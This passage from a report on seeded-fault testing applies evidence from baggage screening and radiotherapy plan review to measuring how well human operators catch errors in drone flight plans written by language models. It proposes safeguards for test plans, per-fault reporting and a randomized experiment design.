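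The American programme also had trouble using its results. In every year that GAO examined, the data airports submitted was incomplete. HSToday reports that the causes included incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploads, and that nobody had analysed the data nationally. After the audit, all airports had received new instructions by November 2016. A drone company should collect its results automatically and make someone responsible for acting on them.

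### Whether more faults change the reviewer

People tend to miss rare faults. Planting faults makes them more common, so operators should miss a smaller share of them, and a test with many planted faults could overstate the share that operators catch in ordinary work. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats in X-Ray Baggage*, people also raise more false alarms when targets are common, and take longer to decide that nothing is there.

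The targets that Becker and colleagues inserted mainly helped people find other targets of the same kind. In one experiment, the hit rate for the kind inserted most often rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, with no change in false alarms. People improved even without feedback, apparently because they expected that kind of target. A seeded-fault programme should therefore not concentrate on one type of fault.

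Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, got a less favourable result when they raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44% and told the searchers. They compared this with the usual arrangement, in which two people search each image. With pictures resembling tumours, hits and false alarms both rose, and d′ stayed about the same. The experiment also changed the number of searchers, so it can't isolate the effect of the extra targets.

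For a drone company with 1,000 plans a year, adding 93 seeded plans in one year would raise the share of faulty plans from 3% to 11%. Spreading them over three years would keep the share near 6% but delay the result. A larger company can keep the share low by pooling results from many operators. A smaller one could vary the seeding rate from month to month and track how often operators reject sound plans. If they reject a larger share of sound plans when the seeding rate is higher, they have become readier to reject, and their measured hit rate is probably too high.

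### Running a seeded-fault programme

In *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds in radiation oncology* (2020), Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly inserted faulty treatment plans into the weekly meetings where doctors review each other's work. The doctors detected 55% of the plans with clinically significant problems. Talcott and colleagues suggest shortening the meetings and routinely inserting faulty plans.

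The faults used in the test should reflect the risks. *Simulated Error Training for the Physics Plan Review*, from the AAPM, a professional association of medical physicists, offers practice plans with errors based on a formal risk assessment. A drone company can draw on its own incidents and on mistakes that operators have caught. These might include wrong altitude references, confusion between similarly named targets, gaps in the photographs, wrong return heights and missing geofence actions. Operators never see plans with faults that the software always rejects, so those faults belong in a separate test of the software.

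To make a seeded plan realistic, the company can change one thing in a genuine plan, then rerun every calculation and build the preview from the changed file. The company should include both large and small versions of each fault, because a circle 25 m too low is easier to notice than one 5 m too low. Before anyone uses a seeded plan, an expert should confirm that it is faulty and that the preview contains enough information to find the fault.

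A seeded plan must not be able to reach a drone even if the operator approves it. The upload software should accept only files whose fingerprints are on a list of genuine jobs. This is safer than blocking a list of seeded plans, because an omission from that list could let a seeded plan fly, while an omission from the list of genuine jobs only keeps a drone on the ground. Editing a seeded plan changes its fingerprint, and the software must still treat the edited version as a test. The plan can also name a drone that doesn't exist, as a second barrier. Before starting the programme, the company should remove the propellers from its drones, approve some seeded plans itself, and check that nothing uploads.

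As soon as the operator decides, the screen should show that the plan was a test, identify the fault and display the genuine plan. After several tests, operators may start to assume that a plan was sound if no such message appears. The company should warn them that it may not be, because the planner's own errors don't trigger a message. It should also leave seeded plans out of emergency launches, where the delay could do harm.

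Operators should know that tests occur, but not when. Knowing this may change their behaviour. *How often do physicians review medication charts on ward rounds?* cites a study in which doctors made significantly fewer prescribing errors once they knew of an audit. This effect is a benefit in a permanent programme, because operators always know they might be tested. The result of a single announced audit may not last after the audit ends.

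An overall hit rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose operators catch 29 of 30 wrong heights, 25 of 30 photograph gaps and 6 of 30 wrong masts. They have caught 67% of the faults overall, but only 20% of the wrong masts, with a plausible range of about 8% to 39%. The company should report each fault type separately, with its range, alongside the false-alarm rate.

The test should also show why people missed a fault. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, one radiation therapist pointed out every error aloud but was distracted and approved all the scans anyway. A better preview would not have helped, because the therapist had already seen the errors. In another part of the same study, none of the physicists noticed missing slices in a CT scan, a fault much like fault C.

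Scores for individual operators need more caution. Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist for use with automatically generated radiotherapy plans*, propose letting people use their planning software only after they have found every error in a set of test plans. If the set contained five faulty plans, someone who normally catches 90% of faults would fail 41% of the time, and someone who catches 60% would pass 8% of the time. A short test is useful for deciding what an operator should practise but is a poor basis for dismissing anyone.

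### The missing experiment

A company can use a seeded-fault programme to measure how its own operators perform. The programme can't easily show which preview works best, because the company may change its planner, training and staff at the same time as the preview. Comparing previews requires a controlled experiment, and none appears to exist for drone plans written by language models. In their trial of LLM-CRF, Ji and colleagues counted successful missions rather than detected faults.

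Nealon and colleagues' studies of radiotherapy plan review offer a partial model for this test. Eight physicists reviewed ten automatically generated plans without a checklist and, two weeks later, ten others with one. Half of the plans in each set were faulty. The physicists found 68% of the errors without the checklist and 88% with it, but they always used it second, so practice may explain some of the gain. In a second study, the researchers randomly assigned trainees to review plans with or without the checklist. They found 53% of the errors without it and 70% with it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

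The physicists found 75% of the plans with a badly scaled dose when they used the checklist and 25% when they didn't. But half of the plans in both studies were faulty, and the researchers report no false-alarm rate.

A drone version should recruit licensed operators who plan flights as part of their work and randomly assign each to one of at least two previews. One preview could show a map and the planner's own description of the plan. Another could show the same map and a summary calculated from the plan file. Everything else, including the requests and the plans, should be identical.

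The experiment also needs a realistic share of faulty plans, preferably containing real mistakes by a current planner. A study in which 3% of the plans are faulty could work as follows:

| Part of the design | Number |
|---|---|
| Operators | 100, with 50 for each preview |
| Plans for each operator | 300, over several days |
| Faulty plans for each operator | 9: three like fault A, three like fault B and three like fault C |
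| Faulty plans of each type for each preview | 150 |
| Review time for each operator | 15 hours, at 3 minutes a plan |

The 3 minutes are close to the 2.7-minute average that *Validation of a Novel Data-Driven Algorithm to Detect Atypical Prescriptions in Radiation Therapy* reports for doctors' group reviews of treatment plans. With 150 faulty plans of each type, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 60% to 75%. In practice, it would need somewhat more operators, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. The experiment would be expensive, which may be why researchers so often make half of the cases faulty. Having a smaller group review plans with a 50% fault rate would show how far results from those cheaper studies apply to ordinary work.

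The main outcome should be the hit rate for each fault type. The researchers should also report false alarms, d′, c and review time, and record which parts of the preview people opened. If an operator edits a plan, the researchers should use the final version to judge whether it counts as a hit.

Before the experiment, two experts should decide which plans are faulty by comparing the operator's request with the flight that the file would produce. This would avoid the problem in *Plan-Then-Execute*, where some plans that experts considered flawed gave the right result. Operators should know that some plans may be wrong, but not how many.

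All of this can take place in a simulator. Chambers and colleagues test how people interact with drones in three stages, first with simulated people, then with real people and simulated drones, and finally in real flights. Simulated people can help find software errors, but they can't show how often a tired operator would overlook a wrong mast in the plan. The experiment therefore belongs in the second stage, where a mistake can't damage anything.

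Finally, the same plans should go through the automatic checks without human review. This condition needs no participants and would show how many faulty plans people stop that the software lets through, and how many sound ones they reject. How much human review adds depends on the other checks in place. *Quality control quantification (QCQ)* used past radiotherapy incidents to estimate that a physicist's review before treatment could detect 63% of them, and that seven checks together could detect 97%, with no further improvement from adding more. If operators in the drone experiment caught no faults of a particular type that the software missed, a company could leave that type to the software.
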